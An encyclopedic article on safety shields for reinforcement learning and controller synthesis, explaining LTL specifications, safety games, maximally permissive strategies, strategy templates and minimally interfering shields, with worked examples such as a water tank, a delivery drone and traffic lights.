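# Permissiveness of safety shields in reinforcement learning and robot planning

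## What a safety shield is and how it is computed

A safety shield is a runtime component that stops an agent, such as a learning program or a robot's planner, from taking actions that could lead to a violation of a stated requirement. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification and an abstraction. The specification is a formula, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), that separates permitted sequences of events from forbidden ones. The abstraction is a simplified model of the agent's environment. At run time, the shield allows any action after which a violation can still be avoided, and it blocks or replaces every other action.

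Safety alone is easy to achieve. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller for the traffic lights at the crossing of a farm road and a highway. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A circuit that keeps both lights red forever meets all these requirements, but it never lets a car cross. A shield's usefulness therefore also depends on its permissiveness, which is how much of the agent's own behaviour it leaves intact.

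Shields have a forerunner in supervisory control theory, which since the 1980s has studied how a high-level controller can disable actions of the controllers below it. They got their name when Bloem and colleagues applied runtime enforcement, the correction of a system's behaviour while it runs, to hardware designs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues then adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

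### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in discrete steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent tries to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time.

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The agent tries to maximise its expected return. The return is the sum of γ^t · r_t over all time steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

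Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use a delivery drone as their example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The drone flies over a grid in which some cells contain buildings, while a wind blows from the southwest. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p and drifts into the building in cell 5B with probability 1 − p. An agent that starts without knowing the grid learns where the buildings are by hitting them. A negative reward for each collision discourages this, but it is only one term in the total reward, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee safety during training or afterwards.

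### Requirements in temporal logic

A specification states what must hold without exception, whereas a reward function expresses what is desirable on balance. To write specifications, researchers borrowed linear temporal logic (LTL) from program verification. Pnueli (1977) analysed programs using two notions: invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, meaning that one situation sooner or later follows another. LTL has operators for both. Its formulas combine simple statements, each true or false at a given step (such as "the valve is open"), using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to later steps.

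| Operator | Written | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G φ | φ is true now and at every later step |
| Eventually | F φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
| Next | X φ | φ is true at the next step |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it |

For the drone, G ¬collision forbids collisions at every step, and F delivered requires that the package eventually arrive. Operators can also be nested, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example G(r ∨ X g), which holds if, at every step, r is true at that step or g is true at the next.

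The two drone formulas belong to different classes, and the difference determines what a shield can enforce. G ¬collision is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. F delivered is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact. A property is a safety property if every infinite run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. No continuation can undo a collision, but a drone that has not delivered after a week may still do so.

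Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") requires that φ not fail before ψ holds (safety) and that ψ eventually hold (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Lamport observes in *Liveness* that "the program terminates" is a liveness property but "the program terminates within a billion years" is a safety property, because an observer can detect the failure after a finite time. Likewise, "deliver the package within 30 minutes" is a safety requirement on the drone.

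A shield intervenes before the point of no return, so it suits safety properties, which have such a point. For liveness properties, it can block states from which the goal is unreachable, but this alone doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the goal. For example, it can keep the drone from draining its battery far from the destination, which would make delivery impossible, but it can't make the drone set off. Könighofer and colleagues note that blocking these states is enough under extra assumptions about the agent, for instance that it occasionally tries random actions and so eventually reaches the goal.

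### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, the shield reads the current state, removes the unsafe actions and lets the agent choose freely from the rest. The learning algorithm then works on another Markov decision process, with fewer actions in some states. In post-shielding, or post-posed shielding, the agent chooses from the full set of actions. The shield sends the chosen action to the environment if it is safe and replaces it with a safe one if it is not.

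With pre-shielding, the agent makes the final choice of action, but its learning algorithm must accept a restricted list of actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that passes the list to such algorithms as a mask with one true-or-false entry per action. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

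Post-shielding can disturb the learning signal. Suppose the agent chose to close a valve and the shield opened it instead. The environment returns a reward for opening the valve, and the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about closing it. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The designer can punish the rejected action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Or the designer can give the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned. The agent may then keep choosing the rejected action, which is harmless because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Under both schemes the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action that the environment received.

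Shields also differ in how they choose the replacement action. If the agent submits a ranking of actions instead of a single one, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and goes outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. TempestPy lets the user supply a fallback rule, which may select a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

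### From specification to list of allowed actions

Wherever the shield is placed, it must distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones in each state, and an action can be unsafe long before anything goes wrong. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but can't avoid crashing if it is moving fast. A check that looked only one step ahead would let the car keep going until it was too late to brake. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore construct the shield by solving a game, which accounts for what can happen arbitrarily far ahead.

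Computing a shield begins with the specification. Any safety formula in LTL can be translated into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and updates its state. Some states are marked safe, and a run satisfies the formula exactly when the machine stays in them. The machine's state serves as a memory of earlier steps. A simple truth table could enforce the first two traffic-light rules, because they concern one moment at a time, but the ban on jumping from one green to the other depends on what the lights showed before. The automaton of Bloem and colleagues for all three rules has states for green on the highway, green on the farm road and red on both, plus an error state that it enters after any forbidden move. Requirements on motion also need memory, because speed relates two successive positions and acceleration relates three. Cano and colleagues prove that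 for a requirement on the k-th derivative of position, a shield that stores the last k states is sufficient, and that in general no smaller memory is enough.

The second ingredient, the abstraction, is also an automaton. It reads the agent's actions together with labels, which are coarse observations of the true state, and it stays in its safe states on every sequence that the real environment can produce. It may also allow sequences that never occur in reality. It leaves out probabilities, so where the Markov decision process has the drone drifting with probability 1 − p, the abstraction records only that the drone can drift. It can also omit every feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the air temperature or the drone's destination, so a finite abstraction can represent an environment with infinitely many states.

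Next, the two automata run side by side in a product game. Each state of the game is a pair (q, q_M), where q is the state of the specification automaton and q_M is the state of the abstraction. In each turn, the environment picks the next observation, and then the agent's side picks an action. The environment plays as an adversary, so a possible gust of wind is treated as one that will come at the worst moment. The agent's side loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state. It wins if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, and Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such outcomes into one "paradise state". The shield is therefore guaranteed to work only in environments that fit the abstraction.

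What remains is to find the states from which the agent's side can avoid losing for ever. The algorithm works backwards from disaster. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set, whatever the agent does. Then it repeats the step with the enlarged set. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) treats the two players' turns separately. With D_i for the set after i rounds, D_(i+1) contains D_i together with

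- every state where it is the agent's turn and all moves lead into D_i;
- every state where it is the environment's turn and at least one move leads into D_i.

Since the game has finitely many states, the set stops growing after finitely many rounds, when it reaches a fixed point. The final set contains the unsafe states and the dangerous ones, where no violation has occurred yet but the agent can no longer guarantee avoiding one. All states outside the set form the winning region W. Könighofer and colleagues give the running time as linear in the size of the game graph.

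Their drone example illustrates the first round. In the part of the game they draw, the drone can fly north or east, and buildings occupy cells 5A and 5B. Cell 4A is dangerous because, whichever direction the drone chooses, the wind can push it into 5B. The second round adds the cells from which the wind can force a crash within two steps, and the third adds those from which it can do so within three.

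Once W has been computed, the shield works by lookup. In game state g, after observation l, a pre-shield returns every action a whose successor δ(g, l, a) lies in W. A post-shield returns the agent's own action if its successor lies in W, and otherwise a fixed action whose successor does. At least one such action always exists, because a state from which every action led out of W would itself have counted as dangerous. So a run that starts in W stays in W, and the agent always has an action available. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield does not disable any action that a correct shield for the same inputs could have allowed.

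If the initial state lies outside W, no shield exists for that specification and model, and the practical remedy is to relax the requirement. If the agent leaves W during operation because the real world behaved differently from the model, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the least dangerous action. Someone also has to connect the model to the real system, which in TempestPy means writing a function that maps each observation to a state of the abstraction. The size of the state space is another practical limit. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer concede that their tool, which lists every state explicitly, suits only small state spaces.

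### A worked example: the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water storage tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the filling level in a way that isn't exactly known. The agent has to learn to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open and none when it is closed, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds.

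In LTL the limits on the level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay in its new position for at least three steps, or three seconds. The specification automaton distinguishes only levels "below 1", "from 1 to 99" and "above 99", so the shield must keep the level within the range from 1 to 99.

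With the valve open, the level changes each second by at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2 litres. With the valve closed, it changes by at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 0. An adversarial environment picks the worst value every time, and the three-second rule prevents the agent from reacting in between:

| Switch | Worst case | Level at the switch | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
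| Open | +2 per second | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| Open | +2 per second | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Close | −1 per second | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Close | −1 per second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent opens the valve at level 93, the water can rise to 99, but by then the agent may close the valve, which stops the rise. Opening it at 94 can cause an overflow, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. If the agent closes the valve at level 4, the water can fall to 1, but by then the agent may open it again, and an open valve lets in at least as much water as flows out. Closing it at 3 can empty the tank, so the shield requires an open valve to stay open below level 4.

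The backward computation finds the same limits without any reasoning specific to tanks. With levels in whole litres, a state consists of the level, the valve setting and the number of seconds that setting must still last. Level 0 is in the unsafe set from the start. The first round adds level 1 with the valve closed and at least one second to go, because the last litre can drain in the next second. The second round adds level 2 with the valve closed and two seconds to go, because the tank can be in the previous state one second later. The set then stops growing at the lower end. Level 3 with the valve open is not in the set, since keeping the valve open is safe there. But closing the valve at level 3 can lead to level 2 with two seconds to go, which is in the set, so the shield removes "close" from the list of allowed actions and leaves the state in the winning region.

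The full product game of Alshiekh and colleagues has 602 states, most of them winning, and their program computed the shield in less than a second. They point out one state in which the shield disables "close" even though closing might well be safe, since outflow could be zero for a second. The shield disables the action because the abstraction also allows an outflow that would make closing unsafe.

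The limits of 93 and 4 apply to switching. Once a setting has lasted its three seconds, the shield allows the agent to keep it beyond these limits. A valve that has been closed that long may stay closed down to level 2, because one more second lowers the level by at most one litre and the agent can open the valve directly afterwards. Similarly, an open valve may stay open up to level 97. At level 1, keeping the valve closed for another second could empty the tank, so the agent has to open it.

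## Maximally permissive shields and when they exist

Many shields can enforce the same specification. The shield for the water tank forbids opening the valve above level 93. A shield that forbade it above level 70 would also be correct, but would take harmless choices away from the agent. For a safety property, one correct shield allows everything that any other correct shield allows, but there is generally no such shield for a liveness property.

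### Comparing strategies by what they allow

In game terms, a shield is a strategy for the agent that can allow more than one move at each turn. It assigns a non-empty set of allowed moves to every history, which is a finite sequence of states that ends with the agent to move. Some papers call this a multi-strategy, because an ordinary strategy assigns a single move to each history. The strategy is winning if every run in which the agent picks only allowed moves satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does.

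Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, compare strategies by their sets of behaviours. Let Beh(v, σ) be the set of all runs, finite or infinite, that start in state v and use only moves that the strategy σ allows. If σ is not winning from v, the set is empty by definition, so a strategy gets no credit for freedom that it grants where it fails. Then σ is at least as permissive as σ′ if

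Beh(v, σ′) ⊆ Beh(v, σ) for every state v.

The ordering is partial, because two strategies may each allow something the other forbids. A maximally permissive strategy allows every behaviour that any other winning strategy allows. A strategy can fail this condition even if no other is more permissive. If a maximally permissive strategy exists, it is unique in the sense that any two allow the same runs.

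The search for maximally permissive controllers is older than shields. In Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, engineers usually look for the supervisor, or high-level controller, that allows the most behaviour possible. Bernet and colleagues add two practical reasons for wanting a permissive controller. If an actuator fails briefly, the controller may be able to make a different move instead of waiting for the repair. And if engineers later refine the controller, a restrictive first version may have already ruled out the refinement they need. Permissiveness also matters for learning, because an agent can only find rewarding behaviour among the behaviour that its shield allows.

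### Safety games have a most permissive strategy

In a safety game, the most permissive strategy allows, in each state of the winning region W, exactly the moves that lead to a state of W. A pre-shield applies this same rule. The strategy wins because the backward computation of W ensures that the agent always has an allowed move and that the run stays inside W.

Bernet and colleagues prove that the "stay in W" strategy also allows everything that any other winning strategy allows. Suppose a strategy τ allows a run to leave W, and let u be the run's first state outside W. The environment can force the run from u into an unsafe state. So τ is not winning, because it allows a run that violates the specification. Every winning strategy therefore allows only moves that stay in W, and the "stay in W" strategy allows all of those.

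The strategy also needs no memory beyond the current game state. The proof works because the agent can switch between winning strategies at any step and remain safe as long as each move ends in W. With a liveness requirement, switching between winning strategies can violate the requirement.

### A two-state game with no most permissive strategy

Bernet and colleagues work with parity games, which are general enough to represent any LTL specification. Each state has a number called its priority. The agent's side wins an infinite run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

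Their smallest counterexample has two states, with priorities 1 and 2, and the agent makes every move. State 1 leads only to state 2. From state 2, the agent can stay or go back to state 1. If it visits state 1 infinitely often, the smallest recurring priority is 1, which is odd, and the agent loses. If it visits state 1 only finitely often, it eventually stays in state 2 forever and wins.

Let σₙ be the strategy that allows up to n returns to state 1, so σ₀ allows none. All of these strategies win, and each is more permissive than the one before. A most permissive winning strategy would have to contain them all, so it would have to allow another return after any number of earlier returns. It would then also allow the infinite run 2, 1, 2, 1, …, which loses, so no most permissive winning strategy exists.

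*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can wait in one state or move to another, and the specification requires it to move eventually. The agent may therefore wait for any finite time, but not forever. A shield that permits every finite wait has no step at which it can intervene, so it cannot prevent the agent from waiting forever.

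In both games the agent can win from every state, so every state belongs to the winning region W. The rule "stay in W" therefore forbids nothing, and an agent that follows it can still lose. This is why a shield that only blocks dead ends doesn't ensure that the agent reaches its goal.

### Only safety games have one

The two-state game is typical. Bernet and colleagues prove that any parity game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Their proof distinguishes two cases, depending on whether every run that stays in W is winning.

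If it is, the specification requires only staying in W. Relabeling the states of W with priority 0 and all others with priority 1 gives a safety game with the same most permissive strategy as before.

In the other case, some infinite run P stays in W and still loses. Take any winning strategy σ. For every finite prefix u of P, define a strategy σᵤ that follows P until u ends or the environment departs from P, and then switches to σ. Each σᵤ wins because the parity condition depends only on what recurs forever, which a finite detour within W doesn't affect. If a winning strategy τ contained every σᵤ, it would allow every finite prefix of P. But a strategy allows an infinite run exactly when it allows each step of it, so τ would also allow P, which loses. Hence no winning strategy contains every σᵤ.

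The word "essentially" is needed because some requirements look like liveness properties but behave like safety properties once we account for what the system can control. Suppose a drone may take off only if the wind drops at some later time. No finite recording of the flight can show a violation, since the wind might still drop later. But the drone can't control the wind, and an adversarial environment would never let the wind drop. The drone can therefore guarantee the requirement only by never taking off, which is a safety property. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) call such requirements reactive safety properties. In *Reactive Safety*, they show that this class is strictly larger than ordinary safety and that an algorithm can translate its members into safety automata. According to Wen and colleagues, maximally permissive strategies exist for exactly this class.

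Even when a maximally permissive shield exists, computing it can take a long time. Wen and colleagues give a doubly exponential worst-case running time for safety formulas in general. The running time is linear in the size of the formula and the number of transitions if the formula only restricts the starting state and relates each step to the next. One of their test problems has this form. In it, two robots take turns moving on a square grid, and one of them must avoid a collision. On a laptop, extracting the maximally permissive strategy took 0.1 seconds for a 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds for a 10-by-10 grid.

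### Covering all memoryless strategies

For liveness, researchers have had to accept a weaker standard than maximal permissiveness. Bernet and colleagues propose a strategy that contains every memoryless winning strategy, one whose allowed moves depend only on the current state. They call such a strategy permissive rather than maximally permissive, and prove that every parity game has one.

A permissive strategy usually needs memory. Consider three states, A and B with priority 2 and C with priority 1. The agent controls every move, and the available moves are A→B, A→C, C→B, B→A and B→B. Repeating the circuit A→C→B→A forever loses, so a memoryless strategy must always forbid either A→C or B→A. Neither option allows every play that the other allows, so even among memoryless strategies there is no single most permissive one. A strategy with memory can allow all the plays from both options by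 permitting one visit to C and forbidding A→C after that.

The general construction uses a counter for each odd priority p. The counter records the number of visits to states of priority p since the last visit to a state with a smaller priority, and its limit is the number of states with priority p. When a counter is full, a further visit carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd priority, as with the digits of a number. A run is lost if it overflows the counter for the smallest odd priority. Since an overflow happens after finitely many steps, the game with counters is a safety game, and its most permissive strategy is to stay in the winning region.

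These limits are high enough to cover every memoryless winning strategy. Such a strategy can't allow two visits to the same odd-priority state without a smaller priority in between, because it would then allow that loop to repeat forever, and the run would lose. The limits are otherwise arbitrary. In the three-state game, a strategy could allow five visits to C, or five hundred, and each higher limit would give a more permissive strategy.

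In effect, the counters replace "eventually" with a deadline. Wen and colleagues measured how a later deadline affects a learning agent's reward. On a 3-by-3 grid, a robot had to avoid a second robot and keep returning to one of two corners. It earned a reward of 1 whenever the two robots were diagonal to each other. The discount factor was 0.9, so no strategy could earn a total discounted reward above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A counter tracked the robot's moves since its last corner visit and had to stay below a fixed limit.

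| Strategy | Maximum discounted reward | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless permissive strategy | 5.74 | 9.9 |
| Counter limit 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 |
| Counter limit 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 |
| Counter limit 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 |
| Counter limit 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 |

The reward approaches the ceiling as the limit grows, but every increase enlarges the game the agent has to learn. Raising the limit from 14 to 20 more than tripled the learning time and increased the reward by less than two per cent.

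### Strategy templates

A template describes a set of winning strategies by conditions on the moves, or edges, of the game graph. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, use three kinds of condition. They illustrate them on a graph with states a to f:

| Kind of edge | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | The agent never takes the edge. | To avoid f, never take d→e. |
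| Co-live | The agent takes the edge only finitely often. | To visit b only finitely often, eventually stop taking a→b, d→b and d→e. |
| Live group | If the run visits a starting state of the group infinitely often, the agent takes some edge of the group infinitely often. | To visit c or d infinitely often, keep taking a→c or a→d. |

Templates can describe sets of strategies that a list of allowed moves can't. In the two-state game, marking the edge from 2 to 1 as co-live describes exactly the winning strategies, although no single strategy contains them all. Unlike such a list, a co-live condition applies to the whole infinite run. It doesn't forbid the edge at any particular step, so a runtime shield built on templates needs an additional rule for when to intervene.

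For safety, the template consists only of unsafe edges and is maximally permissive by the proof above. Live groups, however, can exclude winning strategies. Anand and colleagues show this in an example with states a, b and d, where the agent must visit d infinitely often. At b, the environment chooses whether to move to d or back to a. The template requires the agent to keep taking a→d. Suppose that whenever the agent arrives at a from d, it tries b first, then goes straight to d if the environment sends it back to a. This agent always reaches d within a few moves, so it wins. But if the environment always moves from b to d, the agent never takes a→d, which violates the template's condition.

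Baier and colleagues earlier developed templates that capture all winning strategies. Anand and colleagues accept missing some of these strategies because their own templates are simpler, faster to compute and easier to combine. An engineer can compute one template for each requirement and join them. If the templates conflict, for example because the only edge that satisfies a live group is also co-live, the algorithm has to recompute. The method can miss solutions in principle, but on all 1,400 benchmark games the program found the full winning region. Templates also help when an actuator fails. In the example with c and d, if a→d becomes unavailable, the agent can switch to a→c without solving the game again.

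In the games so far, the two sides take turns, but in a concurrent game they move at the same time, as robots in a shared workspace do. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots on a ring of four cells, one of which has to enter a green cell alone. If that robot always moved clockwise, the other could always arrive in the same cell. The first robot therefore has to choose its direction at random, and it then succeeds with probability 1. For this reason, templates for concurrent games restrict the probabilities of moves. Safety templates are again maximal. The templates for visiting a goal infinitely often and for eventually staying in a set of states are not maximal, but they always contain a winning strategy if one exists.

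Two counterexamples show this. In the first, the agent has to stay in a set of permitted states from some point on. The opponent can choose d, e or f, and the template requires the agent to keep some probability on each of three groups of actions: {a, y} for d, {b} for e, and {x} for f. The template therefore excludes a strategy that chooses a and b with equal probability and never plays x, although this strategy also wins. In the second, the agent must keep returning to a goal, and the template requires the probabilities of playing a helpful action to sum to infinity over all visits. If the agent plays the action with probability 2⁻ⁿ at the nth visit, the probabilities sum to at most 1, so the template excludes this strategy, but Anand, Baier and colleagues show that it wins.

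### Measuring permissiveness with numbers

If the ordering by sets has no top, a numerical measure may still have a best value. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, give each move a weight, which a strategy pays as a penalty whenever it blocks that move. If bᵢ is the total weight of the moves blocked at step i, the mean penalty of a winning run is the long-run average

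lim sup (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n as n → ∞.

A losing run has an infinite penalty. A strategy's penalty is the supremum of the penalties of the runs it allows, and the most permissive strategy is the one with the lowest penalty.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that a most permissive strategy always exists under this measure. They translate the game into another one in which each move represents a set of allowed moves, and the payoff for that move is minus the penalty. Deciding whether some strategy stays below a given penalty is in both of the complexity classes NP and coNP, as is solving a parity game without penalties. However, the translated games can require strategies with infinite memory.

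The average also hides differences that the ordering by sets reveals. If every move in the two-state game has a weight of 1, all winning strategies have a mean penalty of 1. Each must eventually stop allowing returns to state 1, since otherwise the agent could return forever, and from then on it blocks one move at every step. The mean penalty is therefore the same whether a strategy allows no returns or a thousand. All winning strategies count as "most permissive" under this measure, but only because it ignores everything that happens in a finite time.

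Adding penalties instead of averaging them preserves finite differences. In *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, Goeminne and Monmege (2024) use the highest total penalty along any allowed run. They apply this measure to games with several players, each with a target to reach, where a most permissive equilibrium under the ordering by sets need not exist. A total can also be weighed against other costs. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) contains a game in which the agent has to reach a target at low cost. The lowest cost it can guarantee is 6, which requires a penalty of at least 12. The lowest possible penalty is 2, but the guaranteed cost then rises to 16. Which strategy is better depends on how much freedom is worth and on how the weights are chosen.

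### Maximal relative to the abstraction

A shield operates in a real environment that the safety game only approximates. Alshiekh and colleagues connect the results on safety games to real environments by proving that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction makes the action dangerous. They call this minimal interference, but it is a statement about permissiveness because it concerns which actions the shield allows.

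The proof constructs such an environment. Suppose that after some history the shield blocks action a.

1. Build a Markov decision process M′ whose states pair a state of the abstraction with an observation. After each action, let M′ choose at random, with equal probability, among all the next states that the abstraction permits. Every finite sequence of observations that the abstraction permits then has a positive probability, provided that the agent takes the matching actions.
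2. The shield blocked a because, in the product game, the environment could then force a violation using only observations that the abstraction permits.
3. The specification is a safety property, so this violation occurs after finitely many steps.
4. In M′, chance can therefore produce exactly the moves that the adversary would have made. If the agent takes a, a violation has positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

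M′ fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, so the shield could be operating in M′. Any shield that is correct in all environments consistent with the abstraction must therefore block a too. The third step of the proof relies on the property being a safety property, because violating a liveness property can take an infinite sequence of unlucky moves, which may have probability zero.

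The theorem shows that the shield is maximally permissive among shields with the same information, so an action it blocks may still be safe in the real environment. If the outflow of the water tank never exceeded half a litre a second, closing the valve at level 3 would be safe, but the shield would still block it because the abstraction allows a full litre. A more precise abstraction or a weaker specification can make the same construction more permissive. Knowing that a shield is maximally permissive is therefore of little use without knowing the model and the specification.

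Whether a maximally permissive shield exists also depends on what counts as safe. Here safety means that no violation is possible. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that if a specification instead tolerates a small probability of violation, a shield can't in general both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

### Freedom to do nothing

A maximally permissive safety shield allows all safe behaviour, including idleness. The traffic-light controller may keep both roads at red forever. In the grid example of Wen and colleagues, the shielded robot may stay in its cell whenever the other robot can't reach it. A shield that forced the agent to act would forbid behaviour that satisfies the specification, so it would not be maximally permissive.

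If progress matters, it has to come from the agent's reward or from the specification. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) put it in the specification. They build shields from GR(1), a fragment of LTL that can state assumptions about the environment and goals that the agent must keep reaching. When the environment breaks an assumption, their method repairs the specification so that the goals stay achievable, and it weakens a goal only when necessary. A shield that enforces progress this way must forbid some finite delays that another correct shield would allow, unless the requirement amounts to reactive safety.

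## Minimally interfering shields and how they differ

The phrase "minimum interference" has two meanings in the literature. Alshiekh and colleagues use it for maximal permissiveness. Bloem and colleagues use it for a stronger requirement, that the shield change a controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

A minimally interfering shield changes the agent's chosen actions as seldom or as little as correctness permits, so the term has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure change. Permissiveness depends only on the shield, whereas interference also depends on the agent. Even a very restrictive shield doesn't interfere with an agent that already stays within its limits. A list of all safe actions is enough to decide whether the shield should intervene, but not which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

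### Correcting a traffic-light controller

Bloem and colleagues want shields to make small changes because a controller usually does more than its specification demands. A real traffic-light controller may coordinate with neighbouring junctions, respond to sensors and adapt to the time of day, and the safety rules don't cover all of this. A shield that always shows red on both roads would be correct, but it would discard this behaviour.

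Take the first two rules alone: the roads never both have green, and both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. If a vehicle approaches, the only possible correction is red for both. If none approaches, the shield has to act only when the controller outputs green for both, and it can then give green to the highway, to the farm road or to neither. Suppose the designer favours the highway. With h = 1 for green on the highway, f = 1 for green on the farm road and p = 1 for an approaching emergency vehicle, the shield outputs

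h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

Every permitted output passes through unchanged.

The third rule requires a moment of red for both roads before green switches from one to the other. This makes the choice of correction harder, because the correction now affects which outputs are legal at the next step. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can leave the farm road on green or turn both roads red. It must also keep monitoring the controller without knowing which legal output was intended. Bloem and colleagues' shield assumes that one of the legal outputs was intended and tracks all the possibilities in parallel. It records a second violation only if the next output fits none of them.

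To test the shield, they planted two bugs in an existing controller. In a run of 15 steps the shield made two corrections. One was at step 12, when an emergency vehicle approached and the controller left the farm road on green. The other was at step 7, when the controller moved green directly from the farm road to the highway:

| Step | Controller's output | Shield's output | Another legal correction |
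|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Farm road green | Farm road green | Farm road green |
| 7 | Highway green | Both red | Farm road green |
| 8 | Highway green | Highway green | Both red |
| 9 | Highway green | Highway green | Highway green |

The alternative in the last column is just as safe, but it only delays red, so it needs two corrections instead of one.

### Output distance and k-stabilising shields

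Bloem and colleagues measure how much a shield changes a controller's outputs by defining a distance between the two output sequences. The distance is zero for identical sequences, stays the same when both continue with the same output, and grows when they continue with different outputs. One example is the number of steps at which the sequences differ. A second function measures how badly the controller's output violates the specification, for instance by its distance from the nearest legal sequence. An optimal shield always produces a legal sequence, and the distance between that sequence and the controller's never exceeds the severity of the violation.

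An optimal shield therefore can't deviate while the controller can still avoid a violation, because the severity might still turn out to be zero and any deviation permanently adds to the total.

Matching the nearest legal sequence is hard for a shield because that sequence is known only in hindsight. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, the controller must essentially output "left" forever or "right" forever. Its first output is illegal, so the shield must replace it with one of the two. If the shield picks "left" and the controller then outputs "right" at every later step, the shield must overrule it forever, although picking "right" would have required only one correction. A safety shield exists here, and so does a maximally permissive one, but no shield can guarantee a finite number of corrections after one mistake.

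In the practical version of the definition, a k-stabilising shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps once a violation becomes unavoidable, including the current step. Outside this recovery period, it must copy the controller. The design assumes that mistakes are rare. If the controller makes a second mistake before the period ends, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer minimises its deviations.

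Their program starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield. For the traffic lights, k = 1 was enough. The program was also tested on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data line. Some combinations of rules for the arbiter required k = 2, and the computation took between 8 and 242 seconds. For three larger combinations, the program ran for more than an hour without a result.

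The arbiter also shows that a count of corrections can understate a shield's influence. In a test with a planted bug, the arbiter signalled the start of a data transfer too early, and the shield suppressed the signal at one step. The arbiter's internal state still recorded the transfer as under way, so the arbiter started nothing else for several steps, until the suppressed transfer would have finished.

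### Choosing the replacement action

Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one that is "arbitrary but fixed" for each combination of state and unsafe action. A shield that brakes whenever it intervenes is as permissive as one that makes the gentlest possible correction, since both let the same actions pass. If the agent ranks its actions, the highest-ranked safe action is a better substitute because it reflects what the agent was trying to achieve. But many existing controllers output only one action, so they don't supply a ranking.

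Without a ranking, the shield can pick the safe action closest to the rejected one. For outputs made of on-off signals, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the signals that differ. When the farm road has green and the controller asks for green on both roads, keeping only the farm road green changes one of the requested lights, while turning both red changes two.

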